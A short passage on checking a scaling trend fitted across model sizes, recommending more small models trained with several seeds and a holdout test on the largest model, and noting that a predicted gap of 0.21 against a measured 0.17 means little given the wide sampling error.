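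The easiest improvement is to add more small sizes, which take little compute, and train each with several seeds to show how much the gap varies by chance. More small models wouldn't reveal a problem that begins only at the largest size, as the dead neurons did, so the team should also fit the line without its largest model and check how well it predicts that model's gap. The line fitted to the first three sizes predicts a gap of 0.21 for the fourth, and the actual gap is 0.17. But given the sampling error, any gap between about 0.09 and 0.33 would have agreed with the prediction, so passing this test means little until the team has measured the gaps more precisely.
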